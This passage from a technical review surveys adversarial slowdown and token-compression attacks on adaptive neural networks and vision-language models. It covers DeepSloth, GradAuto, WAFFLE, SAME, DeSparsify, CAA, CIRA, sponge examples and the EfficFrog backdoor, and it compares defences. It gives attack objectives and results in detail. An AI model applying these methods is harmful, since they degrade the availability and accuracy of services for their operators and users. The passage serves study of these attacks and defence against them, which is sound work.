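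Computing a separate change for an image takes 30 passes forwards and backwards through the network, far more computation than the part of one pass that the victim loses. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the attack unattractive. A single change for all images avoids most of that work because the attacker computes it only once, in about two seconds from 250 training images. However, its effect is much smaller, and more permissive thresholds reduce that effect further. With the 15% limit, the single change lowered VGG-16's efficacy only from 0.89 to 0.86, whereas separate changes still lowered it to 0.04.

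An attacker without the victim's weights can train a substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting images on the victim. Images made on an MSDNet reduced VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, which means roughly 1.6 times the usual computation. Images made on VGG-16 hardly changed MSDNet's efficacy, which went from 0.89 to 0.87. A VGG-16 substitute trained on a tenth of the victim's training images gave an efficacy of 0.66, and one trained on half of them gave 0.45. A substitute trained on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs with 100 classes, gave 0.63, so the attacker does not need the victim's own data.

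Hong and colleagues also gave images made on an MSDNet to SkipNet, which skips layers and has no exits. The images reduced the share of computation SkipNet saved from about 50% to about 32%, and its accuracy from about 94% to 37%. They therefore disrupt the network generally, and the extra computation may be one effect of that.

### The edge-to-cloud test

In another experiment, a small device runs MSDNet up to the first exit and forwards an image to a data centre only if that exit's prediction has low confidence. Hong and colleagues estimate the round trip to a nearby server at about 11 milliseconds. The device normally forwards 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of the harder Tiny ImageNet images, so the average delays are about 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds, respectively. DeepSloth raises these shares to 96% and 99.97%, and the average delay to about 11 milliseconds for both datasets.

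Hong and colleagues summarise this as a latency amplification of 1.5–5×. In the main text, they compare the victim's delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends computing each change. The added delays of about 3.6 and 10.5 milliseconds are roughly two and five times that. Gu and colleagues also read the range as relative to the attacker's time. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues present the same range as an increase in response time, which the CIFAR-10 measurements contradict. Relative to the ordinary delay, the increase is about 1.5 times on Tiny ImageNet but about 22 times on CIFAR-10.

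The average delays equal the share of forwarded images multiplied by the estimated round-trip time, so they exclude time spent waiting in the server's shared queue. Later attacks on edge-to-cloud systems exploit that queue. The experiment also assumes that the attacker can alter the images before the device processes them, for example through a compromised camera.

### Pushing gates open

Haque and colleagues had already published an attack on layer-skipping networks, ILFO, earlier in 2020. Gu and colleagues call it the earliest availability attack on adaptive networks. ILFO estimates the energy an input will use from the network's intermediate outputs, and searches for a small change to the input that increases this estimate. Pan and colleagues report that it restored more than 84% of the computation SkipNet saves on CIFAR-10 and 81% on ImageNet. If a network normally uses half of the full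 computation, restoring 84% of the saving raises its use to 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.92 of the full computation.

In 2022 Pan and colleagues wrote the objective directly in terms of the gates. GradAuto minimises the visible change to the image together with a penalty for closed gates,

Σₗ λₗ·max(τ − Gₗ, 0),

where Gₗ is the gate value of layer l and λₗ is that layer's share of the total computation. Suppose τ is 0.5, the layers' shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their gate values are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The first gate is already open and adds nothing. The other two add 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.09. When the penalty reaches zero, all layers run.

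Following the gradient of this objective often fails, for two reasons. The first is the gradient's size. Most gates end in a sigmoid function, whose slope is 0.25 at its midpoint but only 0.0066 at a raw score of −5, so the gradient through a firmly closed gate is very small. When a gate opens, its layer joins the computation and the gradient suddenly grows. In a run that Pan and colleagues plot, the gradient jumps at around steps 0, 100 and 250 and stays small for most of the time between. GradAuto rescales the gradient to keep its size within a limit.

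The other problem is direction, because a step that opens one gate can close another. Let a be the direction that raises the open gates and b the direction that raises the closed ones. GradAuto removes from b the part that lies along a:

b′ = b − (a·b / ‖a‖²)·a.

If a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 2), following b would lower the open gates. The corrected direction, (0, 2), still raises the closed gates and, for a small enough step, leaves the open ones unchanged.

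Pan and colleagues report that GradAuto recovered 100% of the saved computation on average. They tested it on two networks that vary their depth, SkipNet and SACT, and on ManiDP, which varies its width. If a network normally uses half of the full computation, GradAuto would raise that to 100%, compared with 92% for ILFO. Pan and colleagues also claim that GradAuto's changes to the image are less visible, which may matter more to an attacker. Gu and colleagues say that the follow-up, GradMDM (2023), further adjusts the size and direction of the gradients to make the changes harder to see.

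An attacker who controls training can build the same uncertainty into the network. In *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues do this with EfficFrog, a backdoor that makes the exits' outputs more uniform whenever an image contains a trigger.

### Text and the patience test

Language models that classify text also use early exits, but many do not test confidence alone. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) compares three designs. DeeBERT stops when entropy is low. PABEE stops once a set number of exits in a row, called the patience, have each agreed with the exit before. PastFuture combines the predictions of the exits already passed with estimates of what later exits would predict.

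Coalson and colleagues attacked these models with TextFooler, an ordinary attack that swaps words for near-synonyms until the label changes, and with WAFFLE, their slowdown version of it. The table gives efficacy on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and on QQP, where it decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Design | QNLI, unaltered | QNLI, TextFooler | QNLI, WAFFLE | QQP, unaltered | QQP, TextFooler | QQP, WAFFLE |
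|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| PABEE | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| PastFuture | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

TextFooler has little effect on DeeBERT's speed, for the same reason that misclassification attacks on images have little effect. It lowered accuracy on QQP from 92% to 67%, but the model reached its wrong answers slightly sooner. Coalson and colleagues conclude that ordinary attacks are generally ineffective at causing slowdown, but their own results for the other two designs don't fully support this. For example, TextFooler removed more than half of PastFuture's efficacy on QNLI. Gu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Varma and colleagues in which three ordinary text attacks slowed a multi-exit BERT as a side effect. Varma and colleagues trace slowdown to confidence that rises and falls from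 layer to layer. An ordinary attack therefore slows a model mainly when it leaves the exits undecided or in disagreement, which it isn't designed to do.

WAFFLE changes a text to push the exits' outputs closer to uniform, and scores it by how close they are. In a two-label task, an exit that gives the labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2, and one that gives them 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9. The attack removes each word in turn to find which ones affect the score most, then tries replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. It rejects any that change the sentence's meaning too much and keeps the one with the highest score. In one example, replacing "He" with "Her" kept a sentence from stopping at any of the 11 early exits.

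Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex exit rules are more vulnerable, because PastFuture lost the most efficacy, but PastFuture also started with the highest efficacy. On the MRPC task, WAFFLE removed about 74% of DeeBERT's starting efficacy, 75% of PABEE's and 70% of PastFuture's. On QNLI, it removed 71%, 81% and 86%. DeeBERT also ran on a different base model from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exit rule.

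Flattening the outputs is only an indirect way to defeat a patience test, because unsure exits can still agree. If every exit gives the same label 51%, PABEE stops early. SAME, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2023, targets the agreement directly. According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, it adds a second term to the loss, which pushes each exit towards a label different from the previous exit's. Every disagreement resets the count. With 12 layers and a patience of 6, a single disagreement between the sixth and seventh layers makes the model run to the end, because the count reaches only 5 in each half. Gu and colleagues report slowdowns of up to five times for SAME across four models of the BERT family.

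Attacks on text are easier to see than attacks on images. For example, WAFFLE turned "I'll work on it if I can" into "I'll task on it if me can". Coalson and colleagues examined 100 of its texts and found mismatched subjects and verbs in 84 and changed names in 31. The proportion of changed words did not predict the slowdown. They found similar errors in the output of ordinary attacks, so bad grammar alone does not explain why a text slows the model. They suggest that ordinary attacks raise the model's confidence in a wrong label more than WAFFLE does, which lets the model stop early.

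### Attacks with less access

TextFooler needs no gradients, so Coalson and colleagues use WAFFLE's version of it to represent the black-box setting. But that version's score depends on the output of every exit, which a commercial service would not normally return. Their transfer tests are closer to a real attack. On RTE, a small inference task, PastFuture's efficacy fell from 0.50 to 0.25 when the substitute and the victim had the same architecture and exit rule, and to 0.29 when they had only the same architecture. Changing the architecture from BERT to ALBERT nearly eliminated the effect, with PABEE's efficacy falling only from 0.22 to 0.21. An attacker therefore gains more from knowing the base model than from knowing the exit rule.

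Coalson and colleagues also looked for a word that would slow the network on any input. They tried adding each of 1,000 random words to the start of movie-review sentences, and "unable" worked best. It reduced efficacy by 9%, or by 18% when repeated three times. The attack requires no substitute model, but its effect is small.

Gu and colleagues describe several attacks that differ in the attacker's access or goal. DDAS (2022) is white-box and forces networks on small devices down their longest path to drain the battery and occupy memory. EREBA (2022) is black-box. It trains a predictor of an input's energy use, then uses it to guide the search for attack inputs. The reported increase in energy use is up to 2,000%. Running the full network could cause that increase only if the ordinary input used less than 5% of the full network's energy, so the figure probably reflects an unusually low baseline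 or energy use outside the skipped layers. SPLAT, published in January 2026, is a black-box attack on multi-exit networks that is also designed to be stealthy. DeepPerform (2022) trains a generator to quickly produce inputs that require heavy computation, which avoids a slow search for each one. It is intended for testing before deployment.

None of these attacks can make a network run more than its fixed number of layers. Neural ODEs, which compute their output by solving a differential equation, instead take as many solver steps as an input requires. Gu and colleagues report that inputs from AntiNODE, an attack on these models, took 335% longer to process than ordinary ones.

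### Adversarial training

Hong and colleagues trained VGG-16 classifiers on attacked CIFAR-10 images and measured efficacy and accuracy. The misclassification attack in the last column maximises the average error of all exits.

| Attacked images used to train the exits | Unaltered images | DeepSloth | Misclassification attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 (89%) | 0.01 (13%) | 0.85 (10%) |
| PGD | 0.61 (72%) | 0.33 (70%) | 0.64 (23%) |
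| DeepSloth | 0.74 (72%) | 0.44 (67%) | 0.82 (14%) |
| DeepSloth and PGD | 0.61 (73%) | 0.33 (70%) | 0.63 (23%) |

Training on DeepSloth images gave the lowest computation under attack, roughly 0.56 of the full amount, but this is still about twice what the model ordinarily uses. The model also lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images and much of its protection against misclassification. Adding PGD images restored some of that protection but lost much of the speed. Hong and colleagues call adversarial training inadequate for these reasons. Even so, it preserved a substantial part of the computational saving and nearly all of the remaining accuracy under DeepSloth, so it can still help an operator who can accept a less accurate model.

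The results for text conflict. Coalson and colleagues trained PABEE on texts generated by A2T, a gradient-based attack, and its efficacy on unaltered inputs fell to 0.04. Attacks could no longer slow the model because it was already running almost in full. When they reduced the patience from 6 to 2 and trained on slowdown texts instead, efficacy on RTE rose to 0.65, but accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing between two labels.

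According to Gu and colleagues, Varma and colleagues had more success with a simpler method, training on texts in which they had randomly swapped about 20% of the words or replaced them with synonyms. This lowered the average exit under SlowBERT, another attack on multi-exit BERT models, from layer 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than on ordinary inputs. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 8 to 18 percentage points. Coalson and colleagues used different attacks and models, so these results don't establish that the training would stop WAFFLE.

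### Cleaning the input

A defender can also try to remove the attacker's changes before the network processes the input. Coalson and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct 50 attacked texts from each of two tasks. For PastFuture on QQP, the average exit moved from 9.6 to 7.1 and accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the average exit moved from 11.5 to 7.5 and accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. Grammarly, a grammar checker, left the average exit almost unchanged. The samples are small, and nobody optimised the texts to survive the correction. Running a large conversational model to protect a small text classifier would use far more computation than the early exits save, so this defence makes sense only if the large model has to read the text anyway.

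DefQ protects image networks with JPEG compression, which many cameras already perform. JPEG represents an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds their strengths, which discards small details. DefQ chooses the rounding to remove the patterns that DeepSloth typically adds. Gu and colleagues report that it restored the early-exit rate to at least 85% on three networks. DefQ's designers expected such transformations to keep working against attackers who know about them. However, Gu and colleagues cite a 2026 test on an edge-to-cloud system in which 12 standard cleaning methods, including ordinary JPEG compression, failed against such attackers. The attackers approximated the gradient through the cleaning step and averaged over its randomness, and the device again forwarded at least 99.8% of attacked images to the cloud.

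Hong and colleagues suggest watching for users whose inputs continue past the early exits more often than expected. This monitoring does not affect the model's accuracy, and it would easily detect a stream of images that all require the whole network. A single compromised camera that sends a few such images would be harder to distinguish from one that has started filming more difficult scenes.

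## Manipulating which tokens a model keeps

An attacker can make a model keep tokens it would normally drop, which raises its computation, or drop tokens it needs, which causes a wrong answer. The first attack works only if the number of kept tokens depends on the input. Many systems fix that number in advance, so an attacker can change only which tokens they keep.

### Adaptive Token Sampling

Besides the tokens for the patches of an image, a vision transformer has a classification token, from which it finally reads the label. In every layer, each token collects information from the others according to attention weights that sum to one. Fayyaz, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Token Sampling For Efficient Vision Transformers*, use these weights to decide which patches to keep. Their method, ATS, gives patch j the score

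Sⱼ = A₁ⱼ·‖Vⱼ‖ / Σᵢ A₁ᵢ·‖Vᵢ‖,

where A₁ⱼ is the attention weight that the classification token gives to patch j, Vⱼ is the list of numbers that the patch contributes, and ‖Vⱼ‖ is the length of that list as a vector. The sum runs over all patches, so the scores add up to one.

ATS then adds up the scores patch by patch, giving a running total that rises from 0 to 1. It places K evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, at 1/(2K), 3/(2K) and so on up to (2K − 1)/(2K). For each point, it keeps the patch at which the running total reaches that point. If several points select the same patch, ATS keeps it once, so the number of kept patches varies between 1 and K.

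Suppose an image has four patches and K is 4, so the points are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the scores are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the running totals are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The first three points select the first patch and the last point selects the third, so ATS keeps two patches. If all four scores are 0.25, each point selects a different patch and ATS keeps all four.

Fayyaz and colleagues chose sampling over top-k selection partly because similar patches share the available attention. Each may then score too low to enter the top k, so the model would lose them all. In the example, the last three patches score only 0.1 each, but together they cover 0.3 of the range, so sampling keeps one of them. Fayyaz and colleagues report that ATS halves the computation of existing vision transformers while preserving their accuracy.

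In two other methods, the number of tokens kept depends on the image. A-ViT calculates halting scores from the first number in each token's internal representation and stops processing a token once its scores reach a threshold. In AdaViT, a small decision network in each transformer block chooses which patches to keep and which parts of the block will process them, so the method combines token selection with layer skipping.

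### Making the model keep every token

Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, attack all three methods with small changes to the image, computed by projected gradient descent. Against ATS, the attack tries to make every sampling point select a different patch by pushing the scores towards a uniform distribution in every layer, much as DeepSloth flattens the outputs of early exits. In the four-patch example, this would raise the number of kept patches from two to four. The next layer would then do twice as much work on individual tokens and about four times as much on comparisons between them.

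DeSparsify attacks A-ViT by pushing the running total of halting scores towards zero, so that no token reaches the halting threshold. It attacks AdaViT by pushing every decision towards "keep".

The attack's second objective keeps the scores for the possible labels close to their original values. Without it, flattening the attention could easily change the label, because the classification token would collect information from the background as readily as from the object.

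Yehezkel and colleagues report that the attack can increase the operations of a model with ATS by 74%, its memory use by 37% and its energy use by 72%. The model therefore ordinarily used about 57% (1/1.74) of the operations it used under attack. As with early exits, the attack can cancel the saving but add little beyond that. An operator can also lower K, which limits the computation for both hostile and ordinary images.

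DeSparsify can make a separate change for each image, one change for all images of a class, or a single change for all images. SlowFormer instead uses a universal patch, a small pattern that the attacker computes once and pastes onto any image to increase the model's computation. The patch is visible but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. No-Skim attacks language models that "skim", or drop unimportant tokens as a text passes through their layers. It makes small changes to the characters or words so that the model keeps more tokens.

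### How compression loses the evidence

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its vision encoder turns an image into tokens, and a language model processes them together with the question's tokens. LLaVA, an openly available model used in most of the experiments below, uses 576 tokens per image. A video can require many thousands, so operators often compress the image tokens by dropping or merging most of them.

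*Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that compressors commonly use top-k selection, which keeps the k highest-scoring image tokens, but differ in how they score them. VisionZip scores tokens by attention inside the vision encoder, before the language model starts. FastV scores them by how much attention each receives from the last token of the question in an early layer of the language model. Since the operator sets k, a hostile image can change which tokens are kept but not how many.

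In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested the effect of adding random noise to images. Noise reduced accuracy more when the model kept fewer tokens. They then gave the compressor the token ranking from the original image while the model processed the noisy one, and accuracy returned almost to its original level. The noise had therefore done most of its damage by changing the token ranking, and the tokens' content remained largely usable.

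Their Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) reorders the tokens deliberately. It changes only the patches that the model considers least important, such as sky or empty road, and tries to move them above the most important ones. For each unimportant token l and important token m, it minimises

−log σ(sₗ − sₘ),

where s is a token's score and σ is the sigmoid function. If l scores 2 less than m, this loss is about 2.13. If l scores 2 more, it is about 0.13. Comparing pairs matters because top-k selection depends only on the order of the scores. A version of CAA that raised the unimportant tokens' scores without comparing them reduced compressed accuracy by 17% on average, whereas the full attack reduced it by 67%. CAA also distorts the content of the tokens it promotes, so that they give the language model little useful information.

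Suppose a driver-assistance system uses a model to check whether a traffic light is red. The patch containing the light has the highest score, 0.20, until the attack raises two patches of sky to 0.21 and 0.22. The attack doesn't change the light's patch, so a model that processes every token can still use it in later layers, even if its early layers attend too much to the sky. A compressor that keeps only two tokens discards the light's token before those later layers run, and they cannot recover it. Keeping three tokens would retain it, so the same image can be harmless at one compression setting and cause a wrong answer at another.

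This makes the attack easy to miss. An operator may test a model with all its tokens and then deploy it with compression, or may compress more heavily when the system is busy. An image that causes an error under heavy load may produce the right answer when an engineer investigates later. An ordinary attack is easier to notice. Even without compression, one such attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy to about 12% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image.

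### Results by compression setting

The next table gives accuracy on POPE when FastV compresses the image in the second layer of the language model. Without compression or an attack, LLaVA answers 97.75% of the questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, answers 95.50% correctly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues computed the attack separately for each setting.

| Tokens kept | LLaVA, original image | LLaVA, CAA | LLaVA, CAA without compression | Qwen2.5-VL, original image | Qwen2.5-VL, CAA | Qwen2.5-VL, CAA without compression |
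|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.18% | 60.49% | 90.03% | 93.25% | 37.94% | 81.67% |
| 40% | 94.04% | 56.18% | 91.02% | 91.65% | 29.41% | 85.78% |
| 30% | 91.64% | 47.59% | 92.28% | 90.03% | 22.19% | 87.46% |
| 20% | 88.42% | 36.33% | 91.96% | 81.99% | 6.11% | 87.46% |
| 10% | 73.95% | 15.93% | 96.46% | 78.46% | 10.83% | 91.08% |

Random guessing would answer about 50% of these questions correctly. Scores far below 50% suggest that the compressed model consistently gives the wrong answer, for example "no" when it has lost the patches that contain the object.

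These results assume an attacker with considerable advantages. CAA requires the model's weights, the question, and the layer and rate of compression, and it may change each colour value by up to 32 out of 255. T-CAA, a version for attackers without this knowledge, computes the change on a substitute model. Because the patches treated as unimportant vary between models, T-CAA also adds a border to the image, meant to make the compressor keep the border instead. When FastV kept 30%, 20% or 10% of the tokens, images made on LLaVA reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 35%, 53% and 66%, relative to its accuracy under the same compression without the attack. They also reduced its accuracy without compression by 14%. A person might well notice the border, which covers about 30% of the patches and can have any colours, though Zhang, Zhang and colleagues consider it unobtrusive because it resembles a margin.

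### Attacks through the vision encoder alone

Many vision-language models use a publicly available vision encoder, even if the rest of the system is private. An attacker can then use the encoder to compute changes to an image without knowing the language model, the compressor or the number of tokens it keeps. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CAGE, an attack that works this way. CAGE is not designed to preserve the answer the model gives without compression.

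Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that an older attack, which distorts all of an image's tokens, had the strongest effect on the tokens with the most attention. Compressors also tend to keep these tokens, so compression removed the less distorted tokens and left the more distorted ones. However, the older attack also distorted tokens that the compressor would drop, which wasted part of the distortion. LLaVA with 16 tokens had 49.7% accuracy under the older attack and 44.4% under a version that targeted only the 16 highest-ranked tokens. Testing a compressed model with the older attack would therefore overstate its robustness.

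An attacker may not know how many tokens the model keeps, so CAGE weights each token by the probability that the model keeps it, P(K > r), where K is the number of kept tokens and r is the token's rank, counted from zero. If K is equally likely to be 32, 64, 128 or 192, the model keeps a token with rank 50 in three of the four cases, so that token gets a weight of 0.75. A second objective gives the most distorted tokens more attention, which makes the compressor more likely to keep them.

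Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, separate the damage that compression causes during an attack from the damage that the attack would cause anyway. They start with questions that the model answers correctly both with and without compression. They count a failure as compression-specific if, after the attack, the model still answers correctly with all the tokens but incorrectly with the compressed ones.

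One experiment tested whether the choice of tokens causes such failures by exchanging a few kept tokens for dropped ones and leaving everything else unchanged. Exchanging 7.5% of the places at random corrected 17.4% of the failures. Using the right answer to choose the tokens corrected 42.0% with the same number of exchanges. The encoder's output therefore still contained much of the evidence, and the language model failed because that evidence did not reach it.

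The CIRA attack tries to reverse the encoder's ranking of the tokens while preserving the content of the important tokens it pushes out, so that the uncompressed model can still use them. Both parts are necessary. In tests with VisionZip, removing the ranking objective reduced compression-specific failures from 18.22% to 3.68%. Removing the preservation objective hardly affected these failures, but it raised the share of questions that the uncompressed model got wrong from 6.92% to 23.10%.

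The following table gives CIRA's rate of compression-specific failures on LLaVA, averaged over three sets of questions. Each colour value in an image could change by at most 4 out of 255, and Li and colleagues used the same altered image for every compressor and setting.

| Compressor | 192 of 576 tokens | 128 tokens | 64 tokens | 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | 8.8% | 14.2% | 23.0% | 26.9% |
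| VisPruner | 7.8% | 11.2% | 17.7% | 23.2% |
| PruMerge | 24.1% | 29.6% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| FastV | 7.5% | 10.9% | 20.4% | 26.3% |
| Average | 12.0% | 16.4% | 24.1% | 28.8% |

Stronger compression increases the failure rate for every compressor, but the rate also depends on which compressor is used. PruMerge with 192 tokens fails about as often as VisPruner with 32. FastV takes its scores from the language model, which CIRA cannot access, but is still about as vulnerable as VisionZip.

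*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but simpler attack, FATA. It reduces the encoder's attention to the 64 tokens that receive the most, while preserving their content. Changing pixel values by at most 2 out of 255 lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the model kept all 576 tokens, 5.5 points when it kept 192, 9.3 when it kept 64 and 15.6 when it kept 16.

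Both groups also tested CAA and CAGE and got very different results. Li and colleagues' figures in the next table are averages over all their settings. Yan and colleagues used the smallest number of tokens at which the model kept at least 80% of its ordinary accuracy.

| Attack | Wrong without compression (Li) | Wrong only with compression (Li) | Uncompressed accuracy retained (Yan) | Wrong only with compression (Yan) |
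|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | 50.20% | 5.92% | 36.6% | 43.1% |
| CAA | 3.32% | 3.24% | 89.8% | 15.7% |
| CIRA | 6.92% | 20.35% | not tested | not tested |
| FATA | not tested | not tested | 96.3% | 22.1% |

Part of the difference comes from the denominator. Li and colleagues count failures among all the questions the model could answer before the attack. Yan and colleagues count failures only among questions the uncompressed model still answers correctly after the attack, so an attack that makes most answers wrong can score highly on the rest. In their test, the uncompressed model kept 36.6% of its accuracy under CAGE, so CAGE's 43.1% failure rate corresponds to only about 16% of the questions the model could answer before the attack. Yan and colleagues also chose questions the model could not answer from a black image, which makes losing visual evidence more harmful. Their test also refills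 all 576 token positions with copies of the compressed tokens before the language model runs, which a system that compresses to save computation would not do.

CAA's lower scores in these tests do not contradict its original results, because Yan and colleagues allowed it one sixteenth of the original change in colour values, and both groups tested it with compressors its designers had not tuned it for. Each rate depends on the size of the change, the compressor and the questions, so none of them measures how vulnerable compressed models are in general.

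### Stabilising the ranking

Li and colleagues tried a defence that ranks the tokens in four copies of an image, three of them shifted by seven pixels, and averages the ranks. Important patches tend to keep their rank when the image shifts slightly, while the patches that CIRA promotes do not. With VisionZip, the defence reduced CIRA's compression-specific failures from 18.22% to 3.39%. When the attacker computed the change on all four copies, the rate rose to 12.70%, compared with 17.04% for the same attack without the defence.

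Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested a defense that masks the parts of an image that a reference model ranks as most important, which should include the patches CAA promotes. The compressed model's accuracy under CAA rose from 33.65% to 66.85%, but its accuracy on original images fell from 84.08% to 65.54%, because the mask removes real evidence when there is no attack.

### When dropping tokens helps

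Gu, Cui and colleagues (July 2026) reported the opposite effect in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*. They argue that image tokens with little connection to the text act as unfamiliar inputs to the language model and disturb its answers. Their method measures each image token's alignment by the strongest attention between it and any token in the second half of the text, then drops the least aligned image tokens in a middle layer.

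They tested this on hallucinations, which are statements about things that are not in the image. Accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of such errors, rose by 0.75%. In image descriptions, the method reduced the share of captions that mention a non-existent object by 8.00%, but reduced the share of mentioned objects that do not exist by only 0.23%. The method also made models more resistant to attempts to bypass their safety training, whereas removing the best-aligned tokens made them less resistant. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* that attention-based pruning generally weakened this resistance, random pruning left it about the same, and merging the image into a few learned summary tokens strengthened it.

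Differences in task explain part of the disagreement with the attack papers. Removing distracting tokens may help a model that describes objects that are not in the image, but reading a street sign requires particular patches. In FATA's tests, the largest loss was on questions about text in images, at 23.8 percentage points with 16 tokens.

The selection rule matters as well, and so does the layer where it is applied. FastV also ranks image tokens by their attention links to the question, but it does so in the second layer, before the language model has had much opportunity to use the image. Gu, Cui and colleagues got their largest improvements between layers 13 and 21 of 28, where dropping an image token loses less because the text tokens have already absorbed information from the image. Late compression does not remove the danger, since T-CAA still reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 40% when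 compression took place in layer 10 and kept 10% of the tokens.

The attacker's knowledge may matter most. Gu, Cui and colleagues used existing collections of test inputs that were not designed to manipulate this pruning rule, and Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know how the model selects tokens. CAA, CIRA and FATA, by contrast, compute each image to change a ranking. The alignment measure is also a ranking based on attention, so an attacker with the model's weights could try CAA's pairwise loss on it. The improvements that Gu, Cui and colleagues report on those inputs therefore do not show that the rule would withstand an attack that targets it.

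Choosing tokens at random would leave such an attacker no ranking to change. In Wang and colleagues' tests, dropping 75% of the image tokens at random lowered LLaVA's average score on four general benchmarks only from 64.46% to 63.02%, about as small a drop as the attention-based methods caused. But such averages are a poor guide to performance on questions that depend on one small detail. If that detail occupies a single patch, a random choice that keeps a quarter of the tokens will lose it three times out of four.

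## Delaying the stop: generated length and speculative decoding

In text generation, the gate is the model's decision after every token whether to stop. Each extra token it generates adds a whole pass, whereas keeping an extra token adds work to passes that the model makes anyway.

### A gate after every token

Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it stops only when the end-of-sequence token ranks first. Suppose this token has a probability of 0.40 and its closest rival, "and", has 0.35. A change to the input that moves 0.03 from the end-of-sequence token to "and" makes the model write "and" instead of stopping. The model then continues from "and", and may generate many more tokens before the end-of-sequence token ranks first again.

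Under sampling, the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities. If it stops with probability h after every token, and the operator sets a limit of G tokens, the average length is

(1 − (1 − h)^G) / h.

If the probability h of stopping at each token is 1%, answers average 100 tokens, and a limit of 1,024 makes almost no difference. If an attack lowers h to 0.1%, the average rises to 641 tokens under that limit and to 983 under a limit of 4,096. The same attack therefore makes answers 6.4 or 9.8 times as long, depending on the limit, which is not a property of the model. Real stopping probabilities vary from token to token, but the limit affects measured results in the same way.

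### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) used an evolutionary search to find inputs that take more time or energy to process than others of the same visible size. The search starts with a pool of random sentences, measures the time or energy each one takes, and keeps the 10% that take the most. It then joins the left part of one kept sentence to the right part of another, changes some words at random, and repeats. The attacker needs no gradients, only a way to measure time or energy.

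For text, the search can exploit both the number of input tokens and the length of the output. A tokeniser may split "Athazagoraphobia" into 4 tokens, the misspelling "Athazagoraphpbia" into 7, and "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" into 16, although each has 16 characters. The attack lengthens the output by delaying the point at which the model stops generating.

With inputs of size 15, the attack multiplied the energy use of two English–German translators by 28 and 31, that of an English–Russian translator by 26, and that of an English–French translator by only 4.3. In two classification tasks, where the model returns a label instead of text, energy use only about doubled, even at size 50. This suggests that output length caused most of the increase in translation. However, in a task that tests what pronouns refer to, which involves no translation, the attack multiplied energy use by 27, and random text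 alone multiplied it by 13.5.

These figures come from white-box attacks. When Shumailov and colleagues sent inputs made for one translator, unchanged, to three others, time and energy rose by factors of 1.6 to 3.3, compared with 26 to 43 on the original translator.

They also attacked Microsoft Azure's commercial translator, using only its response time as feedback. Inputs of 50 characters produced translations thousands of characters long and raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. The 6-second delay is easier to interpret than the 6,000-fold increase, which depends heavily on the low baseline. The researchers' own translators took at least 50 milliseconds for ordinary text on a graphics processor, and they suspected that Azure stored and reused some answers.

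Image classifiers have no stopping gate, so sponge images instead target the energy that some specialised chips save by skipping multiplications by zero. Many networks replace negative internal values with zero, and a sponge image is designed to leave fewer of these zeros. Shumailov and colleagues reported a less pronounced effect than on language models, and it nearly disappeared in later tests by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues. They applied two versions of the attack, one based on evolutionary search and one on gradients, to two classifiers on two datasets. Estimated energy use changed by between −5.3% and +1.7%, and it fell in five of the eight comparisons.

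A perfect attack could raise the classifiers' energy use by at most about 24%, because on ordinary images they already used 81% to 87% of the energy they would need if the chip skipped nothing. The gradient version also maximises the size of the internal values, which can grow without more of them becoming non-zero. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that much simpler attacks have a similar effect in a fraction of the computation time, because nearly uniform images leave few zeros. Such images would let a token-halting transformer finish early, so an input that uses a lot of energy under one mechanism can use little under another. Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip scattered zeros.

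### Aiming at the end-of-sequence token

With access to the model's weights, an attacker can target the gate directly. NMTSloth, a 2022 attack on translators that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe, minimises

(1/n)·Σᵢ (pᵢ(end) + pᵢ(oᵢ)),

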